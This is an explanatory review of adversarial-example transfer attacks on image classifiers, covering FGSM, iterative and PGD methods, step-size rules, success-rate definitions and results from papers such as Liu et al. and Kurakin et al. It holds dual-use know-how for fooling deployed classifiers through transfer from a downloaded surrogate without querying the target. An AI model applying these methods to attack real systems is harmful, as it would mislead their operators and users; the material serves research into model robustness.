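# How perturbation budget and iteration count change the transfer of untargeted adversarial examples

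## How a transfer attack works and what its settings control

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For images, the model is a classifier, a program (today nearly always a neural network) that takes a picture's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. If every pixel value in a photograph shifts by a few units in a computed pattern, a classifier that had labeled the photograph "washer" may give it a different label, though a person would still see the same washing machine.

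Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image computed to fool one model also fools a separately trained model that the attacker may know nothing about. The attacker computes the image using the gradients of the source model (many papers write "surrogate"), then tries it on the target model. Transfer is the main reason these images worry people who run classifiers, because an outsider seldom has the weights of a commercial system but can download a comparable model and use that instead. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues note in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2023) that such an attack also needs no trial queries to the target system, so the system's operator has no suspicious traffic to notice.

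Many factors affect how often the target model misclassifies the image, including the architectures of the two models. The attacker has full control over the perturbation budget ε, which is the most that any pixel value may change, and the iteration count T, which is the number of gradient steps used to compute one image.

Success can mean either of two things. Write f(x) for the label that a model gives image x, y for the true label and x′ for the altered image. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, define an untargeted attack as one that aims for f(x′) ≠ y, so that any wrong label will do. A targeted attack aims for f(x′) = y′, where y′ is a wrong label that the attacker picked beforehand. With 1,000 possible labels, 999 outcomes count as untargeted success and exactly one as targeted success, which makes the two kinds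 of rate incomparable. (A "targeted attack" has nothing to do with the "target model"; untargeted attacks have target models too.)

### One gradient step or many

The attacker usually measures how wrong the source model is with the loss used to train it. For most classifiers this is the cross-entropy loss J(x, y) = −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the model's probability for the true label. At a probability of 0.9 the loss is about 0.1, and at 0.01 it is about 4.6. The gradient ∇ₓJ has one entry for each pixel value, which gives how fast the loss rises as that value increases. Training uses gradients to lower the loss by changing the weights, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and uses ∇ₓJ to raise the loss by changing the image.

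Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the cheapest way of doing this, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, or with 0 if the entry is exactly zero. Each pixel value with a nonzero gradient entry therefore moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, regardless of the entry's size. The whole computation requires only one gradient.

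Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, applied the same step repeatedly with a smaller stride. They named the result the basic iterative method; most later papers write I-FGSM. It starts from x′₀ = x and for t = 0, 1, …, T − 1 computes

x′ₜ₊₁ = Clip( x′ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(x′ₜ, y)) )

Here x′ₜ is the image after t steps and α is the step size, the distance each pixel value moves in one step. The attack takes a fresh gradient at the current image every time, so a pixel value that went up in step 3 may come down in step 4. Clip keeps the result within the budget. For the i-th pixel value, with original xᵢ and proposed new value vᵢ, it returns

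min( 255, xᵢ + ε, max( 0, xᵢ − ε, vᵢ ) )

With ε = 8, a pixel value that began at 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108. One that began at 250 can fall to 242 but rise only to 255, because 255 is the maximum.

The set of images within the budget is called the ε-ball, although a separate limit on each pixel value makes it a box. Projection moves a point outside the ball to the nearest point inside it, which for a box is the value-by-value clipping just given. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update with a general projection operator and call it projected gradient descent (PGD), usually starting from a random point in the ball instead of the original image. In practice, the names often overlap. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) documents a library of attack code that implements the basic iterative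 method as PGD without the random start. MI-FGSM, the momentum variant, changes only the direction of each step and keeps ε, α and T.

### Why tiny changes add up

It is not obvious that shifting pixels by two or three units out of 255 should matter to anything. Goodfellow and colleagues explained it with a linear model, which computes a score by multiplying each of n pixel values by a weight and adding up the products. Write w for the list of weights and η for the list of changes to the image. The new score is

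w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η

so the attack has changed it by w · η. If no entry of η may exceed ε in size, the largest possible increase comes from pushing each pixel value by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, η = ε · sign(w). Each product wᵢηᵢ then equals ε|wᵢ|, and the total change is

w · η = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

The sum of absolute weights, ‖w‖₁, is the L1 norm of w. If the weights have average size m, the change is εmn. (The 2014 text prints η = sign(w) at this point and drops the ε, which the growth of εmn requires; *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) restates the argument with the ε in place.)

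A 224 × 224 colour image has 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 pixel values, because each pixel has a value for red, green and blue. If, for illustration, every weight has size 0.001 and ε is 1, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store, the aligned perturbation moves the score by about 150. Random noise that shifts each value up or down by 1 with equal probability moves the score by zero on average and typically by about 0.4, because nearly all of its contributions cancel. Both perturbations change every pixel value by the same amount and differ only in whether their signs agree with the weights.

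The change grows in proportion to n only if the weights stay the same size as images get larger, a condition that Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues state in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023). If the weights shrank in proportion to 1/n, the change would not grow with n.

The loss of a deep network is nearly linear over a short enough distance, so J(x + η, y) ≈ J(x, y) + η · ∇ₓJ(x, y). Replacing the weights with the gradient in the same reasoning gives FGSM. For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation within the budget. I-FGSM finds the same one, because the gradient has the same signs everywhere and ten steps of ε/10 therefore produce the same image as one step of ε. The iteration count can make a difference only to the extent that the loss of a real network curves between x and the edge of the ε-ball, and the gradient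 signs change along the way.

### The budget in pixel values and in norms

Ordinary digital images store each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, and most work on transfer gives ε on that scale. A budget of 4 is 1.6 per cent of the range, 8 is 3.1 per cent and 16 is 6.3 per cent. At 4, most people would struggle to tell the altered photograph from the original, even side by side. At 8, a faint grain may show in smooth areas such as sky or a painted wall. At 16, anyone who looks for the grain in those areas will see it, though fur or foliage hides it well and the object in the picture remains obvious. Kurakin and colleagues kept most of their experiments to ε ≤ 16, reasoning that people see such changes as slight noise, "if perceived at all". A 2017 attack competition also used budgets from 4 to 16.

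Other papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so that 16 becomes 16/255, or about 0.063. Budgets can mislead if a paper doesn't state its scale. Mądry and colleagues use ε = 0.3 for handwritten digits and ε = 8 for small colour photographs, but on the 0–255 scale 0.3 is about 77, nearly ten times the budget for photographs. Budgets above half the pixel range are not informative, because an attacker can then turn any picture into a uniform grey rectangle, and mislabelling that rectangle doesn't reveal a meaningful weakness in the classifier.

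A limit on the largest change to any single value is a limit on the L-infinity norm of the perturbation, written L∞. The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images as points in n-dimensional space:

L2 = √( Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² )

The L2 distance is the square root of a sum of squared changes over all pixel values, so it grows with the size of the image. Liu and colleagues remove that dependence by dividing the sum by n, the number of pixel values, before taking the root. This gives the root mean square deviation, RMSD = L2/√n, a kind of average change per pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale.

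If every value moves by exactly 16, then L∞ is 16, RMSD is 16, and L2 is 16√n, or roughly 6,200 for the 224-pixel image. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) uses this conversion to set an L2 budget of 16√n alongside an L∞ budget of 16. The two budgets still allow different images. For example, an attacker could move a quarter of the values by 32 and leave the rest unchanged under the L2 budget, but not under the L∞ budget. The best single step also differs. For an L2 budget, it follows the gradient, scaled to length ε, and changes a linear model's score by ε‖w‖₂, whereas the best step for an L∞ budget changes it by ε‖w‖₁.

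Two attacks with the same L∞ limit, such as ε = 16, can change an image by quite different amounts. FGSM moves almost every value to the edge of its allowed range, so its RMSD is close to ε. I-FGSM can leave many values well inside the range when successive steps undo one another, and its RMSD is then lower. For this kind of reason, Zhao and colleagues advise judging visibility by several measures rather than a single norm.

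### Step size and how far an attack can travel

Papers use two rules to choose the step size α for an attack with T steps and a budget of ε. Dong and colleagues set α = ε/T, which divides the budget evenly among the steps. Kurakin and colleagues use a fixed α, which they set to 1, and clip the perturbation to keep it within ε.

Under the rule α = ε/T, a pixel value reaches the edge of the ball only if its gradient sign is the same at all T steps. It can never go past the edge, so clipping to the ball has no effect. For example, if ε = 16 and T = 10, then α = 1.6, and a value that steps up eight times and down twice finishes 6 × 1.6 = 9.6 from where it began.

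With a fixed step size α, the number of steps T limits how far a pixel value can move. Each step changes the value by at most α, so T steps change it by at most αT. When αT is smaller than ε, no value can reach the edge of the budget, whatever its gradients are. For example, with α = 1, T = 10 and ε = 16, the largest possible change is 10. The result is the same as with ε = 10, and raising ε to 32 would not change it.

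The table compares the rules for ε = 16. Its last column gives the typical (root mean square) movement under α = ε/T in a hypothetical worst case where each gradient sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently at every step.

| Steps T | α under α = ε/T | Farthest a value can move, α = ε/T | Farthest a value can move, α = 1 | Typical movement with coin-toss signs, α = ε/T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
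| 1 | 16 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 16 | 5 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 16 | 10 | 5.1 |
| 16 | 1 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 16 | 16 | 3.6 |

A plot of transfer against T means different things under the two step-size rules. With α fixed at 1, going from 5 steps to 10 doubles the distance the image can move, so until T reaches ε/α the curve mixes the effect of more gradient steps with the effect of a larger perturbation. With α = ε/T, the maximum distance is the same for every T, but the distance the image actually moves may shrink as T grows if many gradient signs flip between steps.

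Godfrey and colleagues chose a step size α by treating the signs of the gradient as coin tosses. A sum of T random signs typically has size √T, so after T steps a value in the image is typically about α√T from its start. They used this estimate because some standard choices of α had left their attacks with an effective budget well below the nominal ε, though they grant that the assumption behind it is almost certainly false. For L∞ attacks on images of 150,528 values, their rule gives α ≈ 2ε/(4.36√T). The factor of 4.36 appears because they require only the value that moves farthest to reach the edge of the budget. Under the same assumption, a typical value would get less than halfway there.

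Other authors use simpler rules to make the total path longer than the distance a value must cover. Mądry and colleagues, in their tests across a range of budgets, take 100 steps of size 2.5ε/100, a total path of 2.5ε. This is long enough even if a random start puts a value at one edge of its range, 2ε from the opposite edge. Kurakin and colleagues tie T to the budget. With α = 1, they run min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which gives 5 steps at ε = 4, 10 at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16. Their rule guarantees enough steps to reach the edge, but any comparison across budgets that uses it also compares different iteration counts.

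### Two ways to count a transfer

Suppose an attacker computes adversarial images from n originals, all of which both models label correctly before the attack. Let a be the number of altered images that fool the source model, b the number that fool the target model, and c the number that fool both. Three rates follow:

- white-box success rate = a/n
- transfer success rate = b/n
- conditional transfer rate = c/a

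The transfer success rate is measured over every image the attack produced, including those that failed on the source model. The conditional transfer rate excludes those failures. Papers use both, often under the same name. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks*, call the conditional rate the "fooling rate" and describe it as the most popular measure. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) calls it the "untargeted transfer rate". Dong and colleagues report b/n as the "success rate". Liu and colleagues report the target model's accuracy on the altered images, so an accuracy of 20 per cent means a transfer success rate of 80 per cent.

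Both the source and target models must classify an image correctly before the attack for it to count in the results. Without this requirement, if a target model already mislabels 20 of every 100 unaltered photographs, an attack that changes nothing would have a success rate of about 20 per cent.

An invented example shows how much hangs on the denominator. Two attacks each alter the same 1,000 images.

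| Invented figures | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Images altered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fool the source model | 600 | 1,000 |
| Fool both models | 360 | 450 |
| Fool only the target model | 20 | 0 |
| Transfer success rate | 380/1,000 = 38% | 450/1,000 = 45% |
| Conditional transfer rate | 360/600 = 60% | 450/1,000 = 45% |

Attack B fools the target model more often, but Attack A has the higher conditional rate. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, match each measure to a kind of attacker. With Attack A, someone free to choose which images to send can discard those that fail on the source model and expect 60 of every 100 sent to fool the target model. Attack B is better for someone who wants as many errors as possible from a fixed set of images.

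The two rates are equal when the attack fools the source model on every image, and they can differ more as white-box success falls. Budget and iteration count both affect white-box success, so changing either one also changes which images count toward the conditional rate. If an attack fools the source model on only 600 images, those are probably the easiest ones, and they may be easy for the target model as well. A drop in the conditional rate as T rises could therefore mean that transfer is weaker, or only that the denominator now includes harder images. Kurakin and colleagues reported both measures for the same attacks, and the gap between one-step and many-step attacks is much narrower in one measure than in the other.

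## 2013 to 2016: Larger perturbations transfer better, with gaps

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were the first to measure how often adversarial examples transfer. FGSM did not exist yet, and their attack had no budget. For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r, in L2 distance, that makes the source model answer l. They approximated it by minimising

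c‖r‖ + J(x + r, l)

over r, where c sets the price of distance, and by searching over c for a solution that the source model really does label l. The attack takes many gradients per image. Its result is an image that has barely crossed into the wrong label on the source model, at whatever distance that took. On the target model they counted every error, so their transfer figures are untargeted even though the attack aimed at a label.

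Most of their tests used MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. They reported distortion as the RMSD. When they tested adversarial examples made for each of six small classifiers on the other five, error rates ranged from 2 to 87 per cent. Fooling one linear classifier took an RMSD of 0.14 (about 36 on the 0–255 scale), and the resulting examples fooled the other five models 34 to 76 per cent of the time. Fooling another took an RMSD of only 0.062 (about 16), and those examples fooled the other models 2 to 23 per cent of the time.

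The source model changed along with the distance, so the extra distance may not be the only cause. Some of the errors were also unrelated to the attack. The first of those two classifiers mislabels 21.2 per cent of its unaltered training images, and its error rate was between 21 and 25 per cent on the examples from four of the other five models.

### Stretching the same perturbation

A second experiment by Szegedy and colleagues comes much closer to isolating the effect of distance. They split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on the first half, and network C, which had the same layer sizes as A, on the second. They then computed minimal perturbations of the test digits for each network, scaled every perturbation up to an RMSD of 0.1, and tested it again. The table gives the target model's error rate.

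| Source → target | RMSD about 0.06 (15 on the 0–255 scale) | RMSD 0.1 (25.5) |
|---|---|---|
| A → B (same training half) | 26.2% | 98% |
| B → A (same training half) | 6.25% | 96% |
| A → C | 5.9% | 43% |
| B → C | 5.1% | 22% |
| C → A | 8.2% | 27% |
| C → B | 8.2% | 50% |
| Gaussian noise, all three targets | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

Lengthening a perturbation requires no new gradient and leaves its direction unchanged, so the jump from 6 to 96 per cent in the second row is due to length alone. Random noise of the same two sizes barely changed the error rate, which is about 2 per cent on unaltered digits. Sharing training data also helped a great deal. The longer perturbations transferred almost perfectly between models trained on the same half of the data, but at most 50 per cent of the time between models trained on different halves.

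Anyone who wants to repeat this needs to correct two details in the paper. It describes the enlargement as 40 per cent, but going from 0.06 to 0.1 is an increase of two-thirds. Its formula divides each perturbation by the L2 norm and multiplies by 0.1, which would shrink the RMSD to about 0.004. Dividing by the RMSD instead gives the reported 0.1.

### Broad regions or small pockets

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial images sit in "pockets" that are rare but lie near almost every ordinary image, much as there is a rational number near every real number. Their own enlargement test fits badly with this idea, because making a perturbation two-thirds larger should usually carry the image out of a tiny pocket.

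Goodfellow and colleagues rejected the pockets and argued that direction counts for more than the exact point. Their linear view gives a definite prediction about budget and transfer. Write g_S for the gradient of the source model's loss and g_T for the target model's. An FGSM step computed on the source raises the target's loss by about

ε · (sign(g_S) · g_T)

If the dot product sign(g_S) · g_T is positive, the target model's loss rises in proportion to ε. Suppose the target model mislabels the image once its loss has risen by m. The attack then transfers at every ε above m / (sign(g_S) · g_T) and at none below it. Because each image has a single threshold, the transfer success rate over many images cannot fall as ε grows.

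As evidence, they took one MNIST image of a 4, moved it along its FGSM direction by varying ε from negative to positive values, and plotted the network's ten logits, the raw scores that it turns into probabilities for the ten digits. The curves are close to straight lines joined at a few corners. The network gives the right answer only in a narrow band around the original image, and beyond that band the wrong labels persist over a wide range of ε. This is good evidence against pockets, but it doesn't measure transfer, because it concerns one image and one network, which also supplied the gradient.

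Goodfellow and colleagues also trained an ensemble of twelve networks on MNIST. At a large budget of ε = 0.25 (about 64 on the 0–255 scale), examples computed to fool the whole ensemble gave it an error rate of 91.1 per cent. Examples computed on just one member were nearly as effective, giving the ensemble an error rate of 87.9 per cent.

### Five ImageNet models

Handwritten digits are an easy case with ten labels. Liu and colleagues studied transfer on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, using five large networks: ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNet-152, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They picked 100 photographs that all five label correctly, computed adversarial examples on each network and tested them on the other four.

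Their main attack minimises −log(1 − p(y | x′)), which pushes the probability of the true label toward zero. They ran it with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes to past gradients. The formula can include a penalty on distance, but they set the penalty to zero because they found that Adam stays near its starting point anyway. The distance therefore depended on the learning rate, which scales Adam's steps.

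With a learning rate of 0.125, the average RMSD was between 1.2 and 1.6 on the 0–255 scale, and the transfer success rate ranged from 0 to 16 per cent, with a mean of 8 per cent over the 20 source–target pairs. With a learning rate of 4 and 100 iterations, the RMSD rose to about 23, and the transfer success rate ranged from 61 to 95 per cent, with a mean of 80 per cent. Every image fooled its source model in both runs, so a change in the number of images counted can't explain the difference.

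A stricter count includes only images whose true label drops out of the model's five most probable labels. By this count, the small perturbations failed on 15 to 25 of the 100 images even on the source model, and on 98 to 100 of them on other models. They had mostly pushed the true label out of first place and no further. The large perturbations transferred at a mean rate of 58 per cent by the same count.

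An RMSD of 23 is a lot of distortion, and any image degraded that badly may confuse a classifier. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding Gaussian noise at eight strengths, with 100 random draws per photograph.

| Average RMSD of the noise | Lowest error rate among the five models | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 0.7% | 2.6% |
| 14.4 | 5.8% | 12.1% |
| 23.6 | 14.5% | 33.2% |
| 36.5 | 33.5% | 64.4% |

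At the distortion used in the main attack, noise alone produces a mean error rate of about 23 per cent. That is far below the 80 per cent for transferred adversarial examples, so most of the transfer comes from the direction of the perturbation. But GoogLeNet was both the model most sensitive to noise at that strength and the one that other models' adversarial examples fooled most often, at 88.5 per cent on average. Some of the apparent transfer at a large budget is probably ordinary damage to the image, and that share must grow with the budget.

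Liu and colleagues also raised the transfer rate by computing the perturbation on four models at once. When they tested it on the fifth, it succeeded on 94 to 100 per cent of images at an RMSD of only about 17.

### One step against a hundred at equal distortion

Liu and colleagues also ran two one-step attacks, FGSM and the fast gradient method, scaled to match the optimised attack's RMSD of 23. The fast gradient method is the L2 version of FGSM and follows the gradient itself. These are the mean transfer success rates from each source to the other four models.

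| Source model | 100 optimised steps | One step along the gradient | One step along the sign (FGSM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 84.8% | 85.5% | 77.8% |
| ResNet-101 | 81.8% | 83.5% | 74.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.5% | 79.3% | 72.5% |
| VGG-16 | 84.8% | 85.5% | 81.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 67.5% | 78.5% | 62.0% |
| Mean | 79.7% | 82.5% | 73.5% |

The optimised attack beat FGSM from every source. It was nearly level with the plain gradient step, except with GoogLeNet, where it trailed by 11 points. With only 100 photographs, a single rate near 80 per cent has a standard error of 4 points, so differences of one or two points are not meaningful. On the source models, the optimised attack succeeded 100 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for the gradient step and 93 per cent for FGSM.

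By the stricter count, the plain gradient step transferred at a mean rate of 64 per cent, the optimised attack at 58 and FGSM at 51, and the gradient step had the highest rate from four of the five sources. This is weak evidence that a hundred steps improved white-box success without improving transfer. But the paper gave readers in 2016 no reason to conclude that more steps reduce transfer. Kurakin and colleagues reported a sharper contrast that year, using L∞ budgets of 16 or less.

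### The smallest distortion that transfers

Besides counting successes at a fixed distortion, Liu and colleagues measured how much distortion each image needs for the attack to transfer. This is easy with a one-step attack, because every image it can produce from an original x lies on a single line, x + Bδ, where δ is the gradient direction (or its sign) and B is the distance travelled. For each image, they took δ from VGG-16 and increased B in steps of 0.1 until both VGG-16 and ResNet-152 gave a wrong label. They call the RMSD at that point the minimal transferable RMSD.

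They then plotted the share of photographs whose minimum lies at or below each RMSD. The curve reaches 100 per cent at an RMSD of 80.91 for the gradient step and 86.56 for FGSM. Both curves have a long tail. At an RMSD of about 24, the gradient step from VGG-16 fooled ResNet-152 on 80 of the 100 photographs, but the last photograph needed more than three times that, an average change of nearly a third of the pixel range. The gradient step generally needed a smaller perturbation than FGSM, as one would expect when the measure is RMSD.

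A binary search would have been much cheaper than testing every 0.1. It tries a value in the middle of the range, discards one half and repeats. But it relies on each image having one threshold, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account, and some images have several. Liu and colleagues plotted one. As B grows along VGG-16's gradient, ResNet-152 soon gets this photograph wrong, then gets it right again, then wrong, then right, and finally wrong. (They count four separate intervals of B that fool ResNet-152, though the sequence they spell out contains three.)

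Suppose an image fools the target model when B is between 3 and 5, and again when B is 12 or more. A binary search between 0 and 16 first tries 8, where the model classifies the image correctly, so it discards everything below 8. It then converges on 12 and misses the smallest value that works, which is 3.

The curve counts a photograph as transferable at every distance from its minimum onward, even in the gaps where ResNet-152 labels it correctly again. The share of images that fool both models at exactly B can therefore be lower than the curve at B, but never higher. The curve also cannot fall as the distance grows, although a success rate measured separately at each budget can. An average over many images can rise smoothly while individual images move in and out of error, provided that more enter than leave. Later distortion curves mostly report such averages, which hide the gaps.

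### Decision regions, a hole and gradients at right angles

Moving farther in a damaging direction can restore the right answer because the direction δ comes from the gradient at the original image, and the loss surface curves. Some distance away, moving along δ may no longer increase the loss.

To see how the loss bends, Liu and colleagues mapped the labels that each of the five networks assigns around a photograph x of an anemone fish. They chose two perpendicular directions, δ₁ along VGG-16's gradient and δ₂ at random, and coloured each point (u, v) by the label the network gives to x + uδ₁ + vδ₂. In all five maps, the correct label occupies an area around the centre that extends less far along the gradient, in either direction, than along the random direction. Moving backward along the gradient at first makes the true label more probable, but it still takes the image out of the correct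 region sooner than a random move does, which couldn't happen if the loss were linear.

The outlines of the correct regions nearly coincide across the five networks, which Liu and colleagues offer as a partial reason for transfer. An image well outside one outline is usually outside the others too. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) supports this with measurements showing that, along a given direction, the distance from the image to one model's boundary is on average larger than the distance between that boundary and a second model's.

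Unlike the other four maps, VGG-16's has a small hole inside the correct region where the network gives a wrong label. An attack that stops at a tiny perturbation can land in this hole and fool VGG-16, while the other networks still label the image properly because it lies deep inside their own correct regions. A longer perturbation in the same direction passes through the hole, crosses a stretch where VGG-16 is right again and then leaves the common outline, where the other networks fail as well. This would account for the 8 per cent at small distortion and the 80 per cent at large. Liu and colleagues offer it only as a possible, partial explanation. The map shows a single slice through one photograph, so it can't support a stronger claim or show how common such holes are.

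Their measurement of gradients is broader, covering all 100 photographs. For each pair of networks, they computed the cosine of the angle between the two gradients at the original image. The averages lie between 0.01 and 0.04, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. They took this as evidence against Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, in which different networks learn similar weights and so are fooled by perturbations in the same directions.

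However, the linear account requires only that the dot product be positive, and even a small positive cosine has an effect. If the target's loss were linear, a step of L2 length B along the source's gradient would raise it by B · cos θ · ‖g_T‖, where θ is the angle between the gradients. A step of the same length along the target's own gradient would raise it by B · ‖g_T‖. At a cosine of 0.02, an attacker using the source's gradient would therefore have to go 50 times as far for the same increase. This calculation is rough because no network stays linear over such distances, but it agrees with the general pattern that an RMSD near 1 is enough for the source model, while transfer to other models takes an RMSD in the tens.

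### Confidence as a substitute for distance

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, controlled the strength of an attack without setting a distance at all. Write Z(x′)ᵢ for the logit of label i and t for the wrong label that the attacker wants. Their attack minimises the squared L2 distance plus a constant times

max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

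The inner difference turns negative once t has the highest logit. It can keep lowering the total until t leads every other label by κ, after which the outer maximum prevents it from lowering the total further. With κ = 0, a tie is enough, much as it was for the minimal perturbations of 2013. A logit lead of κ makes t e^κ times as probable as the next most probable label, so κ = 20 requires odds of about 485 million to 1. The attack searches for the image nearest the original that has this lead, and a larger κ generally makes that image more distant.

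Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the data and raised κ, the logit lead required for the wrong label, from 0 to 40. They built each example to produce a chosen wrong label, then plotted transfer twice, once counting only that label as a success and once counting any error. The success rate rose linearly up to κ = 20 and stayed near 100 per cent from there. When the target network was trained with defensive distillation, a method meant to make networks harder to attack, the rate reached 100 per cent only at κ = 40. Raising confidence on the source model evidently improves transfer just as raising distance does, but κ values aren't comparable across networks. The distilled network's logits were roughly 80 times as large as the ordinary network's, so a lead of 20 would be trivial on the distilled network and enormous on the ordinary one.

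Raising κ improves transfer only up to a point. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, repeated the test against a distilled network, counting only the intended wrong label as a success. The Carlini–Wagner attack's success rate peaked at nearly 88 per cent when κ was 40. Their own variant, which also penalises the L1 norm of the perturbation, reached almost 99 per cent at κ = 50. They explain that beyond the peak, the optimiser may fail to find any image with the required lead on the source model. *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) also finds the maximum at κ = 50 and gives the same reason. The fall therefore comes from white-box failures and does not show that very confident examples transfer badly.

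Chen and colleagues included ten-step I-FGSM in their comparison, and it transferred less than 2 per cent of the time. They attributed this to its lack of a confidence parameter. But I-FGSM does have a perturbation budget, ε, and their implementation set it, for each image, to the smallest value on a grid that fooled the source model. If the transfer test used those images, the low transfer rate reflects the tiny budget at least as much as the ten steps.

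## 2016 to 2017: The finding that one step transfers better than many

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues tested transfer among four ImageNet classifiers of the Inception family. Networks A and B are Inception v3 and differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. Network C is Inception v3 with a different activation function, and D is Inception v4. For each pair of source and target networks, the researchers used the source's gradients to alter 1,000 randomly chosen photographs at ε = 16, then had both networks classify the results.

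They compared three attacks. FGSM takes one step of 16. The basic iterative method (I-FGSM) takes 20 steps of α = 1, as their rule for T prescribes at this budget. The iterative least-likely-class method also takes 20 steps of 1, but it heads for one particular wrong label, the label that the source model considers least probable for the unaltered photograph. If y_LL is that label, each step computes

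x′ₜ₊₁ = Clip( x′ₜ − α · sign(∇ₓJ(x′ₜ, y_LL)) )

The minus sign makes the attack lower the loss for y_LL, which raises that label's probability. Kurakin and colleagues devised the method because ImageNet has many closely related labels, and an attack that can succeed with any wrong label may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another.

The conditional transfer rate from A to B was 56 per cent for FGSM, 46 per cent for the basic iterative method and 13 per cent for the least-likely-class method. FGSM had the highest rate for all 12 pairs of different networks. The order was reversed on the source models, which mislabelled an average of 66 per cent of FGSM's images, 76 per cent of the basic iterative method's and over 99 per cent of the least-likely-class method's. The paper's abstract describes one-step attacks as "the best for mounting black-box attacks", those made without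 access to the target's weights. Liu and colleagues, who compared attacks at equal RMSD instead of equal ε, had found no such disadvantage for attacks with a hundred steps.

### Counting every image

The conditional rate leaves out adversarial images that don't fool the source model, and FGSM produces more of those. In an appendix, Kurakin and colleagues give the target's error rate over all 1,000 images. For transfer from A to B, it is 52 per cent for FGSM, 51 per cent for the basic iterative method and 32 per cent for the least-likely-class method, so FGSM's lead over the basic method shrinks from ten points to one. The table averages the paper's rounded percentages over the 12 pairs. Top-1 counts any wrong answer, while top-5 counts an image only if the true label is not among the model's first five answers.

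| Attack | Top-1, conditional | Top-1, all images | Top-5, conditional | Top-5, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54.3% | 50.8% | 43.8% | 25.9% |
| Basic iterative | 38.8% | 46.2% | 14.3% | 16.6% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 11.9% | 30.8% | 5.8% | 11.3% |
| FGSM's lead over basic iterative | 15.4 points | 4.6 points | 29.6 points | 9.3 points |

FGSM's lead when all images are counted is small but probably real, because it appears in all 12 pairs. The one-point lead from A to B could easily be chance on its own, since the difference between two rates near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 2 points if each rate comes from its own sample of 1,000. Much of the overall lead comes from the pairs with network C as the source, where it averages 8.3 points, compared with 3.3 points for the other pairs.

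The all-image figures also include photographs that the target gets wrong without an attack. Inception v3 gets about 22 per cent of ImageNet photographs wrong by the top-1 count and about 6 per cent by the top-5 count. If those photographs all stay wrong after the attack, FGSM causes new errors on about 37 per cent of the rest, the basic method on 31 per cent and the least-likely-class method on 11 per cent. The conditional rates have a milder form of the same problem, because Kurakin and colleagues required the source model to label the unaltered photograph correctly, but not the target. Two networks with 22 per cent error rates won't get exactly the same photographs wrong, so some of the 12 per cent for the least-likely-class method must be errors the target makes without an attack.

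A rough reconstruction accounts for the other eleven points of FGSM's lead. Of 1,000 photographs, about 220 are misclassified before any attack. If those stay misclassified, FGSM newly fools the source on about 440 and the basic method on about 540. Multiplying these counts by the conditional rates gives roughly 240 images that fool both networks for FGSM and 210 for the basic method. The basic method therefore produces nearly as many transferable images as FGSM, but many more that fool only the source.

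The basic method does worse on the top-5 count. The same arithmetic gives about 180 images for FGSM and 97 for the basic method, although the basic method pushes the true label out of the source model's top five far more often (74 per cent of images against 47). In most of the basic method's transferred errors, therefore, the target model's first choice is wrong but the true label is still in its top five.

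An oddity in the 2016 data probably makes FGSM look better than it is. After 20 steps, the basic method still failed to fool its own source model on about a quarter of the images, and where it succeeded, it usually removed the true label from the top five as well. If a more reliable attack had fooled the source on that quarter, and an extra fifth of those images had then fooled the target, FGSM's top-1 lead over all images would have disappeared.

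In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) attacked a ResNet-50 on 1,000 images with ε = 16, using ten steps of 1.6 for I-FGSM, and counted errors over all images. I-FGSM fooled the source 99.6 per cent of the time and FGSM only 49.2 per cent, but FGSM did better on all seven of the other networks without a defence. It reached 54.6 per cent on VGG-16, against 36.5 for I-FGSM, and 32.8 per cent on Inception v3, against 17.7. On ViT, a transformer rather than a convolutional network, FGSM reached only 11.9 per cent and I-FGSM 7.5. One step therefore still transfers better than plain I-FGSM when errors are counted over all images, and in this benchmark its advantage is larger than the 2016 appendix would suggest.

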